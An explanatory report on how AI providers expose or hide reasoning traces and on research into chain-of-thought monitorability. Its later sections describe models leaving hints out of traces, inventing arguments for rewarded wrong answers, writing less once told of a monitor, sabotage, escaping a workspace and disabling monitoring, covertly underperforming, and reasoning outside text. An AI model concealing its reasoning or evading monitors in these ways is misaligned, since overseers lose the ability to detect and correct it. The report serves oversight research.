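# Who should see an AI model's reasoning: choosing visibility by deployment setting

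## What is a model's reasoning, and who might be allowed to see it?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate work before it gives an answer. Language models generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it. A model that goes straight to the answer therefore has nowhere to try an approach and drop it. A reasoning model's working becomes part of the input it uses to generate the answer. This working is the model's reasoning trace, which researchers more often call its chain of thought. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts*, likens it to a scratchpad where models write down ideas, in English, to keep track of them.

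The technique began as a prompting trick. In 2022 researchers at Google Brain and the University of Tokyo found that adding the words "Let's think step by step" raised scores on mathematics benchmarks by as much as 340 per cent, according to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, an essay from the newsletter Asimov's Addendum. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model, o1, to reason this way, and other companies followed.

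A trace is often much longer than the answer because most of the work in it doesn't need to appear in the answer. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, says the model restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons the ones that fail. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a similar guide from mid-2026, says this can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. In one of its sample responses, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, which leaves 162 for the answer. In another, the model answers a question about the capital of France in six words, and even a summary of its reasoning takes about seventy.

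The trace is also less guarded than the answer, and developers keep it that way on purpose. They train answers to be polite, accurate and within policy, but *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading AI companies, advises them, all else equal, not to train traces to "look nice". Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, explain that penalising particular content in the trace puts pressure on the model to hide its intentions rather than change its behaviour. Traces therefore stay unpolished, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, warned that they may include reasoning about answers that would break its policies. (OpenAI has since reorganised the document, as it announced in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec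 for more capable and beneficial AI*.) OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, says in a passage quoted by Search Engine Journal that traces can also contain made-up content, and that developers should filter, moderate or summarise them before showing them to users.

The trace is still an incomplete record, because much of a model's computation never becomes text, and the trace can mislead readers about the part that does. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, call visibility a "disclosure property", meaning that readers can see the trace, but its visibility doesn't establish that it is accurate or complete.

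### Five forms of delivery

The raw trace is the reasoning text exactly as the model wrote it. Anyone who runs a downloadable model can read it, and a few providers also show it in their own products.

Most closed models come with a reasoning summary instead. At Anthropic, a second model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. Li and colleagues argue that a summary may drop the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that a reader needs to judge how firm a conclusion is, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They did not test this, since their experiments used raw traces. Asimov's Addendum complained that outsiders had no tool for checking a summary against the original reasoning.

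An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a database query or a web search. It pauses each time it calls a tool, and it needs its earlier reasoning to continue when the result comes back. A provider that wants to keep the raw trace private, and may not be storing the conversation, sends the customer the reasoning in an encrypted block. The customer returns the block unchanged with the next request, and the provider's server decrypts it. A customer can therefore hold thousands of complete reasoning traces in its own systems without being able to read any of them.

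A provider can also omit the readable text altogether, which is the default on Anthropic's recent models. The customer receives an empty field with the encrypted block attached and still pays for every token of the hidden reasoning, but the answer starts to arrive sooner.

Progress updates, the newest of these forms, are notes of a sentence or two on what an agent has just found and what it will do next. In Anthropic's sample, an agent fixing a login fault reports that the retry code never refreshes an expired token and that it is editing the file. The model writes these notes for the person watching, not to get the work done as it does with the trace, so an update can be true and useful but contain little about how the model reached its decision.

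### Five readers

In practice, a provider decides separately for each reader whether to show a model's reasoning. *When the Chain Breaks*, a 2026 paper on diagnosing reasoning errors, surveys the major providers and lists in separate columns what each one shows in its chat product and what it returns through its API, the interface that other companies' software calls.

The operator builds the product, and the user talks to it. The operator receives whatever reasoning the provider releases and decides how much of it to show the user. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, neither the operator nor the user saw the raw trace, though both might see a summary.

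The provider's monitor sees the model's reasoning and scans it, along with the model's actions, for signs of misbehaviour. The monitor may be an employee, but it is usually another model because there are too many traces for people to read.

An outside evaluator checks the provider's claims without working for the provider. Davies and Bearman would open raw traces to a restricted group that includes governments, accredited researchers and evaluators embedded in the companies. There is a precedent in a pilot assessment from early 2026, when developers shared internal models and their raw traces with METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems.

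People often forget that other agents can read a model's reasoning too. One agent may receive another's trace as plain text, or it may take over a conversation along with its encrypted blocks. Providers also decide which models can use another model's blocks. On Anthropic's own API, Claude Fable 5.2 can use the reasoning blocks of the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 cannot use those of Fable 5.2. If an operator switches from the stronger model to the weaker one halfway through a task, the weaker model continues without the earlier reasoning.

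### Four settings

How much of a model's reasoning each reader should see depends on where the model is deployed. In consumer chat, the provider is usually also the operator, so it controls the model, the interface and the monitoring, and can change any of them quickly. Anyone with an account can attack the system to extract forbidden content or to collect outputs for distillation, which means training another model on them. A wrong answer mostly harms the user, who often has no expert at hand to catch the mistake.

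An enterprise agent divides control between two companies. The provider holds the model and has first control over what leaves it. The operator writes the system prompt (the standing instructions, which users normally do not see) and picks the tools. Attackers do not need an account, because they can plant instructions in an email or web page that the agent will later process, a technique called prompt injection. Both companies can monitor the agent, but each has only part of the information. The provider can read the raw trace, while the operator knows what a given refund or deleted file meant for the business. The agent may harm the operator, its customers, or people who never knew that an AI was involved.

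With a self-hosted open-weight model, the operator downloads the trained parameters and runs them on machines it chooses. The operator can see the raw trace by default, and the provider is not involved. In its August 2025 model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI says that determined attackers could retrain the models to get past their safety refusals, and that OpenAI would have no way to add protections or revoke access. It also says that companies may have to build their own versions of the safeguards that come with OpenAI's hosted products. If they do not, nobody is monitoring, and the operator's users and the public bear the risk.

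A multi-agent pipeline splits one task among several agents, and each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. The agents may run on different providers' models under different operators, so no single party controls the whole pipeline. An attacker who compromises one agent can try to compromise the others through the messages it sends. When the damage comes from the agents' combined actions, each agent's monitor may find nothing wrong. The person harmed is at the end of the pipeline and has little chance of telling which agent made the error.

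These settings overlap, of course. A hospital could run a pipeline of open-weight models and put a chat window in front of it.

### An invented example: the disputed charge

Suppose a bank runs an assistant on a closed model from an outside provider. A customer disputes an £84 hotel charge. The assistant looks up the account and replies that the bank will not refund the charge, because it matches a hotel booking the customer made in March.

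The trace behind that one-sentence reply is several hundred words long. It contains account data, including the customer's recent purchases and two earlier disputes. It restates an internal rule to refund charges under £100 without investigation, unless the customer has already disputed two in the past year. It also includes a doubt that the reply leaves out: the hotel name on the charge differs slightly from the name on the March booking, so these may be two different hotels.

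How much the customer learns would depend on how the provider delivers the reasoning. If the provider omits the trace, the customer has only the flat refusal. From a progress update, the customer might learn that the assistant is comparing the charge with earlier bookings, which is true but gives them nothing to contest. A summary might include the doubt, or it might state that the assistant checked the account and found a match, in which case the customer gets the same refusal in friendlier words. The raw trace contains both the doubt and the rule.

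| Reader | What the reader gains | What the reader could misuse |
|---|---|---|
| User (the customer) | Learns that the match is doubtful and can send proof | Learns the £100 rule and can fit false claims to it |
| Operator (the bank) | Finds the weak match and can correct the decision | Can profile the customer from data gathered for one dispute |
| Provider's monitor | Can catch a model that states doubtful matches as fact | Sees customer data and a rule that belong to the bank |
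| Outside evaluator | Can compare traces with replies over many disputes | Could leak account data or the provider's methods |
| Other agents (say, one handling complaints) | Can continue the case without repeating the search | Could carry the data and the rule to an attacker who has hijacked them |

Different parts of the trace suit different readers. Showing customers their own account data does little harm, but an evaluator doesn't need the names. The bank needs to see the rule and has good reason to keep it from customers. Seeing the doubt would help every reader, and the customer most. Any setting that shows or hides the whole trace will therefore give some reader too much or another too little.

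### What has to be weighed

Attacker access concerns who can get to read a trace. Anyone who signs up can read a trace on a public chat screen, but only a handful of people, and whoever manages to deceive them, can read one in an evaluator's secure room. Davies and Bearman give two reasons why developers withhold raw traces: rivals could train their own models on them, and a trace sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Operators also have secrets to protect, such as the bank's rule.

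Monitoring is a reason to let somebody read the raw text, but not obviously a reason to let everybody read it. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend public disclosure because it expects an audience to create pressure to sanitise the trace, which would make it less useful to monitors. This is plausible, but the Forum's brief offers no measurements to support it. The Forum's members also have a commercial interest in keeping traces private, a motive that OpenAI stated openly in 2025.

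Recourse is a person's practical ability to understand, contest and correct a decision that affects them. Asimov's Addendum argues that the risks of hidden reasoning fall more on the people and firms who rely on the output than on the developers who hide the reasoning. The essay proposes graduated access: full traces for enterprises that use AI in critical work, enough data for safety researchers to test their methods, and decision processes that regulators can audit. That scheme would give access to the bank, but not to the customer with the £84 charge.

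## What do vendors show today, and how has that changed?

The bank in the disputed-charge example can show its customer only as much reasoning as its provider releases. As of late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI (formerly xAI, the maker of the Grok models) release summaries at most under their standard settings. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China and Mistral in France return the reasoning itself as readable text. As recently as the spring of 2025, developers could still read full traces from Claude, Gemini and Grok models.

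### Summaries, if the developer asks

Developers who build on Claude control what they receive with the `display` field, which has three values, none of which returns the raw reasoning trace. "Summarized" returns a readable summary of the reasoning. "Omitted" returns the same block without the text. "Updates", which Anthropic still labels beta, returns an agent's progress updates but not its reasoning.

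Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and their predecessors return summaries of their reasoning by default, while models from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards omit them. A company that upgrades from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 without changing this setting stops receiving summaries, although it can restore them with one line in its request. Anthropic offers omission for speed, which makes sense for products that never display reasoning. Speed is a weaker reason to make omission the default, because a company may want summaries in its logs even if users never see them.

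The "updates" value suits an agent whose user wants only a status line. The status notes are condensed too. The model writes a longer note, the customer receives a sentence or two of it, and the full version goes back to the model in encrypted form. The notes are a poor record of what an agent did, because the model can skip them and writes fewer during long chains of tool calls. If the developer chooses "summarized" instead, notes and reasoning summaries arrive together and look the same.

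The encrypted copy of the reasoning comes in a field called `signature`, whatever the `display` value. Sometimes Anthropic also redacts part of the reasoning for safety, and the customer then gets a separate kind of block with no readable text. A developer might try to get around these limits by asking the model to write out its reasoning in the answer, but recent Claude models may refuse.

OpenAI and Google also leave summaries off until the developer requests them. OpenAI offers "concise" and "detailed" versions, depending on the model, and an "auto" value that picks the most detailed one available. Some customers must first verify their organisation, which OpenAI says is "to ensure safe deployment". OpenAI also has a counterpart to Anthropic's progress notes. On GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, developers can label an agent's interim messages "commentary" to keep them apart from the final answer.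 An agent might write that it will inspect the logs before proposing a fix.

According to Google's developer guide, *Gemini thinking*, each stretch of reasoning always includes a thought signature, Google's equivalent of the encrypted block, and can also include a thought summary. Developers who turn summaries on may still not get one if the request was too simple to need much reasoning or if the reasoning took the form of images, which may have no text summary.

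SpaceXSI is slightly more forthcoming than the other three vendors. The sample code in its *Reasoning* receives a summary from Grok 4.7 without setting any option for it. The summary, for a projectile problem, goes through the calculation line by line and then checks why the launch angle makes no difference. It reads much like a real trace, but customers can't check how close it is to one. They also can't test Anthropic's assurance that its own summaries preserve the "key ideas" of the reasoning.

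### Reasoning returned in full

DeepSeek's November 2026 guide, *思考模式* ("Thinking mode"), describes a much simpler arrangement. Reasoning is on by default, and the trace arrives as ordinary text in a field beside the answer. In the guide's example, a user asks for tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The trace shows that the model needs tomorrow's date before it can call the weather tool, and then shows it working out which day to look up once the date comes back. Any developer could follow this and see at once if the model had picked the wrong day.

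Mistral Large 4 always reasons and returns its reasoning text, according to Mistral's *Reasoning*. With Mistral Small 4 and Mistral Medium 3.5, developers get the full text if they set the reasoning effort to "high" and no text if they set it to "none".

Moonshot AI's *Thinking Models* says that Kimi K2.7 Code always returns its reasoning and Kimi K2.6 does so by default, but it says only that reasoning from the flagship Kimi K3 "may be returned". This could just be loose drafting, but a developer who needs the reasoning for every request has no assurance of getting it from K3.

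None of these three companies describes a summarising step, so the text appears to be the trace as the model wrote it. They also have less to gain from hiding it, since all three publish open-weight models, and anyone who runs one can read its traces.

| Provider | Returned by default | Can be switched on | Does any setting return the raw trace? | Billing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7 and later) | Answer and encrypted block | Summary, or progress updates alone | No | All reasoning tokens, as output |
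| OpenAI | Answer, plus an encrypted block if OpenAI isn't storing the conversation | Summary | No | All reasoning tokens, as output |
| Google | Answer and encrypted signature | Summary | No | All reasoning tokens, added to the answer's |
| SpaceXSI (Grok 4.7) | Answer and encrypted block, with a summary in the sample code | Nothing further | None described | Reasoning tokens count towards the total |
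| DeepSeek | Answer and readable trace | Nothing further | Yes, by default | The guide gives no rule |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi K2.6 and K2.7 Code) | Answer and readable trace | Reuse of earlier reasoning on K2.6 | Yes, by default | Reasoning counts towards the output limit |
| Mistral (Mistral Large 4) | Answer and readable trace | Nothing further | Yes, by default | Reasoning adds to output tokens |

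### Why the customer stores text it cannot read

Encrypted blocks exist because the model has no memory between requests. Each new request has to supply everything that the model needs to know, including its own earlier reasoning. With the bank's assistant, the exchange would go like this:

1. The bank sends the customer's complaint and a list of the tools that the model may use.
2. The model works out that it needs the account history and asks for it. The provider's server encrypts the reasoning and returns it to the bank with the tool request.
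3. The bank looks up the account. It then sends back the complaint, the encrypted block, the tool request and the account history.
4. The server decrypts the block and puts the reasoning back in its original place in the model's input, and the model carries on from there.

If step 3 left out the block, the model would have the account history but not its reasons for requesting it. Some providers reject the request in that case. A request to a Gemini 3 model fails if the signature is missing from the first tool call in any step of the current turn, according to Google's *Thought signatures*. Developers can also lose blocks by accident. Anthropic cautions that code that keeps only ordinary thinking blocks will silently drop the redacted ones and break the exchange.

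A provider can avoid the back-and-forth by storing the conversation on its own servers. xAI's *Generate Text*, a guide from May 2026, describes this as the default. The company kept prompts, reasoning and answers for 30 days, and the customer needed only an identification number to continue. After 30 days, or if the customer had declined storage, the customer had to supply the history. In the guide's example, the customer asks how big the universe is and then how stars form. To ask the second question without relying on the server's copy, the customer sends back the first question, more than a thousand characters of encrypted reasoning and the model's first answer, followed by the new question.

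OpenAI automatically returns encrypted blocks to customers who have turned storage off, including organisations whose agreements bar it from retaining their data. These customers need the blocks to run long agent tasks without leaving a copy of the reasoning on OpenAI's servers. SpaceXSI now sends a block by default with every Grok 4.7 reply through its main interface, but says this does not stop it from storing the trace.

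A model needs its earlier reasoning sent back to maintain continuity, but this does not require encryption. DeepSeek requires customers to return earlier reasoning in plain text when an agent uses tools, and rejects requests that leave it out. Mistral does the same and warns that removing the text makes later answers much worse. Encryption keeps customers from reading the reasoning and lets Anthropic verify that Claude wrote what comes back, which plain text alone would not allow. OpenAI also discards reasoning blocks that a customer moves to another organisation or to a less capable model, as a safeguard against distillation.

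Hidden reasoning now lasts longer. Older Claude models dropped the reasoning from a finished turn when the user sent a new message, but Opus models since Claude Opus 4.5 keep it for the whole conversation by default. OpenAI made the same change with GPT-5.6. If the reasoning of the bank's assistant on Monday includes a doubt that its reply leaves out, that doubt could therefore affect what it tells the same customer on Thursday if the conversation continues. Neither the customer nor the bank could read the doubt on either day.

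### From hidden to open and back

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, set the pattern for closed models. ChatGPT users saw a summary of its reasoning. Developers using the API saw neither the reasoning nor a summary, though they paid for the reasoning tokens. OpenAI cited its competitive position as one reason for hiding the raw reasoning.

DeepSeek did the opposite in January 2025, when it released R1 with its reasoning traces visible. Apidog's *DeepSeek API*, a third-party copy of the company's early documentation, shows that the hosted service returned the chain of thought at the same level as the answer. Within weeks, OpenAI began showing fuller summaries for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, but still not the raw text.

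For a few months, vendors seemed to be moving toward showing more of their models' reasoning. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 with its full reasoning visible. Google let developers read the raw thoughts of its Gemini models. Grok 3 Mini followed in April, and Box, a cloud storage company that offered the model to its customers, told them that "the raw thinking traces are accessible".

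The closed providers then began replacing full reasoning with summaries. Anthropic did this with the launch of Claude 4 in May 2025, and Google replaced its raw thoughts the same month. In October 2025 Anthropic still returned full reasoning from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it told customers who needed the same from a Claude 4 model to contact its sales team. Anthropic later omitted the summary by default too, returning it only if the developer asked.

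By May 2026, xAI was offering Grok's encrypted reasoning on request, but the summary field in its example was empty. xAI added readable summaries with Grok 4.7. So the closed providers have settled on much the same compromise, rather than simply becoming more secretive each year. Customers can get a summary, and the provider keeps the original reasoning.

In their developer guides, the companies say little about why they withhold raw reasoning. Anthropic says that summaries keep the benefits of reasoning "while preventing misuse", but doesn't specify there what the misuse would be. OpenAI cites distillation as its reason for discarding some encrypted blocks, but in the same guide gives no reason for not exposing raw reasoning. Google says its summaries give developers insight, which is true but doesn't explain why it withdrew the fuller version.

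### What developers complain about

Developers had used raw traces to find out why a prompt failed, and a summary is a poor substitute when the fault lies in a detail that the summariser dropped. Summaries may also stop arriving. In *Missing Gemini thought summaries*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer reported that requests to Gemini 3 Pro Preview had suddenly stopped returning summaries unless the answer was streamed piece by piece. This is one report and may describe an ordinary bug, but a company that relies on summaries for debugging depends on a feature that the provider can change at will. In 2025, Anthropic said that the way it summarised reasoning was "subject to change".

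A more serious complaint is that saved logs can lack the model's reasoning. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the session logs that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves on the user's computer, and finding a 600-character signature but no text where the reasoning was expected. Claude Code can display a summary on screen, but McCanna compares it to a compressed image whose lost detail can't be recovered. McCanna warns developers to know this "before you promise anyone an audit trail".

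McCanna is right about the local files, since Anthropic holds the key. Even the lost record would have had limits, because a raw trace may not reflect what produced the answer. As McCanna acknowledges, developers can still log an agent's inputs, outputs and actions. Those who call the API directly can also save summaries. At the bank, a log of actions would show that the assistant looked up the account and refused the refund, but not that it had doubts about the hotel's name, which an auditor of this decision would most want to know.

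Developers also object to paying for tokens they can't see. In a sample response from Google, nearly two thirds of the generated tokens are reasoning. Google and OpenAI both mention that if reasoning uses up the whole output limit, the customer may pay for a response with no visible text. To avoid this, OpenAI suggests that developers new to these models reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. When a Claude model retains its reasoning from earlier turns, Anthropic charges for that reasoning again as input on each new turn.

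Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7 let developers ask for less reasoning but not switch it off. Providers have a reasonable case, up to a point, for charging for reasoning that customers cannot see, since generating the tokens costs the same whether or not anyone reads them, and the customer gets a better answer for the money. The harder problem is checking the bill, because OpenAI and Google report how many reasoning tokens each request used but customers have to take that number on trust. DeepSeek and Mistral provide the reasoning text, so their customers can count the tokens themselves.

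## How much does reasoning reveal to someone watching for misbehaviour?

Suppose the bank's assistant refuses the £84 refund and its trace gives the March hotel booking as the reason. The real cause might be something missing from the trace, such as the customer's broken English. The trace would then be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect what produced the answer. A monitor could still learn from the doubt in the trace about the hotel's name, which wouldn't appear in a log of actions.

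A reasoning trace can be useful evidence of misbehaviour even if it doesn't faithfully explain the model's answer. Researchers test faithfulness by checking whether traces mention things that demonstrably changed the answer. To test whether traces help catch misbehaviour, they give one monitor the trace and another only the model's actions and answers, then compare what each catches. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* argues for treating these questions separately because consistent faithfulness is a very demanding standard that most safety work may not need.

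### Do models write down what swayed them?

In April 2025 Anthropic tested the faithfulness of models' reasoning by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were right and some deliberately wrong. Some were bland, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Others were more troubling. In one, the researchers told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system, gave it the answer, and left it to decide whether to use the information. Once they had established that a model was using a hint, they searched its reasoning trace for any mention of the hint.

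Claude mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time and R1 only 39 per cent. For the group of hints that included the unauthorised access, Claude's figure was 41 per cent and R1's was 19 per cent. The traces that left out the hint were on average much longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't just being brief.

Anthropic then trained Claude on harder mathematics and coding problems, hoping that a model that relied more on its trace would also reveal more in it. Faithfulness rose at first, then levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on another. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. The trace often contained an invented argument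 for the wrong answer.

A monitor that relied on those traces would have missed nearly all the cheating. But a model that already has the answer to a quiz question doesn't need to work it out, and Anthropic acknowledged that its questions were too easy to require a trace. On harder tasks, a model may be unable to leave its real reasoning out of the trace. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that monitoring traces works best against harms that require complex reasoning and fails against harms that don't. Both models are also long out of date, so the percentages don't describe current models.

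### What a monitor gains from the trace

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared monitors that could see the reasoning trace with monitors that could not, using 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. In some evaluations, the researchers made one change to the model's surroundings, such as adding a hint, and asked whether a monitor could tell that the change had affected the answer. In others, they chose problems with few possible solutions, such as a mathematics question that can be solved only with certain theorems, and asked the monitor which steps the model had taken. In the rest, the monitor had to predict something measurable about the output, such as whether a coding agent had cheated on its tests.

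The score, g-mean², is the share of misbehaviour cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 90% of misbehaviour cases and clears 80% of innocent ones scores 0.72, while a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

In almost every setting, monitors that read a model's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions and answers. The longer a model reasoned, the easier it was to monitor. One exception was a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), where scores were very low.

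OpenAI also found ways to increase monitorability. A company can run a smaller model for longer instead of a large one briefly, and get nearly the same ability with reasoning that is easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computing a "monitorability tax". A company can also question the model afterwards. When researchers asked a model whether it had done something "sketchy" and gave the monitor the new trace, detection improved. It improved less when the monitor got only the model's reply. OpenAI concluded that models are not forthcoming in their answers to users but happen to reveal more in their traces, which puts anyone who sees only the answers at a disadvantage.

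According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its monitoring of reasoning traces would probably have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 if it had been running.

In 2025, some people worried that more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, would make models' reasoning less useful for detecting misbehaviour. OpenAI checked two of its large training runs and found no material decline, though it warned that much larger runs might differ. In early 2026, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", but by September that description fitted its newest model less well.

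### GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models, mainly Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. As in 2025, some monitors read only the reasoning, some saw only actions and outputs, and some saw everything.

Part of the decline appeared even when OpenAI did nothing to encourage evasion. On the 2025 evaluations, monitors that read only the trace did worse with Astra than with Sol for most trace lengths, and so did monitors that saw everything. Most of the gap comes from Astra writing less. Its traces are shorter, sometimes empty, and often lack the evidence a monitor needs. The gap mostly disappears when Astra writes at length, except in a test of destructive actions and a medical test where the patient's opinion sways the answer. In those tests, the trace contains what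 look like independent reasons for what Astra did.

In coding tasks with no legitimate solution, Astra's traces also use softer wording than Sol's. They tend to describe a workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol's more often describe it as bypassing the constraint. OpenAI calls this consistent with more motivated reasoning but doesn't take it as proof of deliberate concealment.

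Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol. Part of the difference is real progress, since in two tests Astra said more openly in its final answers what had influenced them. But in another test, where both models smuggled out the same confidential figures, monitors caught Astra more often because it hid the figures less skilfully.

The more alarming results come from tests in which OpenAI ordered Astra to misbehave, and usually to hide it as well.

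| Test | What OpenAI told Astra | Monitor that reads only the trace | Monitor that sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2025 evaluations | Nothing to encourage evasion | Did worse than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths | Also did worse at most lengths |
| Attack on a decoy server | To attack | Caught every successful attack | Caught every one |
| The same attack | To attack, and that a monitor reads its trace | Caught substantially fewer | Caught every one |
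| The same attack | To attack and hide it | Caught fewer still | Caught every one |
| Sabotage of a copy of OpenAI's internal services | To sabotage and hide it | Missed substantially more than with GPT-5.6 Sol | Missed almost none, if tailored to the test |
| Escape from a restricted workspace | To escape and disable a monitoring process | Missed some, mainly when Astra reasoned briefly | Missed none |
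| Deliberate failure on a quiz about dangerous knowledge | To fail and evade detection | Caught under 11%, against nearly 100% with GPT-5.6 Sol | Caught almost none, with either model |

The decoy server test matters most for interpreting the other results because it separates the effect of knowing about a monitor from the effect of being ordered to evade it. Astra seldom attacked the decoy on its own, so OpenAI had to order the attack. In the second version of the test, Astra was told that a monitor was reading its reasoning trace but was not ordered to be discreet, and it responded by writing much less. Some successful attacks had no trace at all.

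Seeing the model's actions let the monitor catch the misbehaviour in most of these tests, but not when Astra failed on purpose. A command that deletes a database looks destructive whatever the model was thinking, but a deliberate wrong answer looks the same as one given in ignorance. The only evidence of intent is in the reasoning trace, and Astra can keep that evidence out. OpenAI says that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This is a serious problem because companies decide whether a model is safe to release partly by testing what it can do.

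OpenAI's production monitoring was also weaker than the monitor OpenAI tailored to the sabotage test. The production system ranks the problems it finds and calls in the security team only for those in the top rank. Astra sometimes kept its sabotage below that rank. In one case Astra also got past the tailored monitor, by presenting a forbidden change as a small permitted test during real work.

#### Control over the trace

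OpenAI separately measured how well Astra can shape its trace on request by pairing exam questions with instructions about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lower-case letters. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9 per cent of cases, Sol in 16.1 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7 per cent. When told to think about anything except the trivia question it was answering, Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and still got the answer right. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran its own version of the test and measured compliance of 93 per cent for Astra and 48 per cent for Sol.

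A model that can't control what it writes in its reasoning trace can't remove signs of misbehaviour from it, and until Astra this inability was a large part of the reason for trusting traces. Writing in lower case on request isn't evasion, but it does show some of that control. OpenAI doesn't know why the control has grown, though it is fairly confident that it didn't directly grade the traces to any significant extent. Unlike in previous models, the control increased during Astra's reinforcement learning. It rose together with the ability to work without a trace, which makes sense because a model that doesn't need its trace can write anything there.

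The institute also found that, without any reasoning trace, Astra could solve about half of the competition mathematics problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, while Sol could solve about half of those that take 3.6 minutes. The institute cautioned that Astra's training data may have included some of the problems, which would inflate its result.

Long and difficult reasoning still shows up somewhere, which limits how much a model can hide. OpenAI gave Astra an ordinary coding job and a secret mathematics problem, hard enough to need between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output, and asked it to hide the solution in its code. Astra could solve some of these problems, but a monitor with access to everything always detected the hidden work.

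#### How worrying is this?

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the findings rest largely on tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and that Astra violates security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. The first point is fair, but there was no such instruction behind the shorter, vaguer traces on the 2025 evaluations or Astra's silence when it learned that it had a monitor.

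The evidence that Astra behaves well also depends partly on monitoring. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both models, and its monitor raised 34 serious flags against Astra and 73 against Sol. Astra's lower count could mean that it behaves better or that its misbehaviour is harder to detect. Better behaviour is the more likely explanation for the drop in serious flags, because they cover acts such as deleting cloud data without asking, which are visible without the reasoning trace. The count is much weaker evidence about subtle faults.

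### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind report

OpenAI has published the most detail, but the other two leading American developers describe a similar trend. Davies and Bearman reviewed what all three had disclosed by mid-October 2026, before the release of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful line, Mythos, and reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its trace than Claude Mythos Preview, at least with the prompt that worked best. Anthropic also keeps finding some unfaithful reasoning in its behavioural audits, though less in its more powerful models.

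Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its past models. It also described Argon's reasoning as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation", and found that Argon controls its reasoning trace no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro once trace length is taken into account. Argon's reasoning sounds better for monitoring than Astra's. But each company chose its own tests, so a reader can't rank the three models from these reports.

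### Reasoning that never becomes text

Anyone who relies on traces assumes that a model has to write in order to think for long. In a standard language model, each token passes once through a fixed stack of layers, which limits how much work the model can do before it has to write something down. A technique called recurrent depth loosens that limit by running some layers repeatedly before the model produces the next token, so more of its reasoning can happen in internal numbers rather than readable text.

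Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) carries a TechCrunch report that Astra makes limited use of this technique. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed it. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, did not know whether this made Astra much harder to monitor, but he worried that OpenAI could now massively increase the recurrence. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt feared a natural progression towards models that reason almost entirely out of sight. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that preserving trace monitoring was a core goal of the company's research.

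The reports don't explain everything about Astra, since OpenAI is quite confident that architectural changes did not give the model its new control over its trace. Astra's traces plainly still matter, because without them the hidden mathematics problems would have gone unnoticed. But adopting recurrent depth could make a developer's next model both more capable and less readable. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, to which OpenAI belongs, advised developers to prefer designs that need written reasoning until other methods give similar insight.

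Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) shows that the company is already preparing for the possibility that reasoning traces will stop being monitorable. In that case, it expects to rely next on AI control, meaning safeguards that should hold even if a model is working against them.

### What does a summary leave out?

All these experiments gave the monitor raw traces. Most customers of closed models can get only summaries, and many companies now depend on these for their logs. They should expect to catch less misbehaviour, but nobody seems to have measured how much less. OpenAI tests monitors that read the trace, the actions or both, but doesn't report results for a monitor that reads the summaries customers get. Any provider could measure the difference by running the same monitor on the same tasks, once with raw traces and once with summaries.

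The closest thing to a measurement is of how often reasoning summaries were missing. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra through the ordinary customer interface, up to 80 per cent of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. The institute had planned to monitor summarised reasoning in its cyber evaluations, and it warned that the gaps could undermine such monitoring if they persist in real deployments. A company that relies on summaries for oversight faces the same risk, and it would most want them on long agent tasks.

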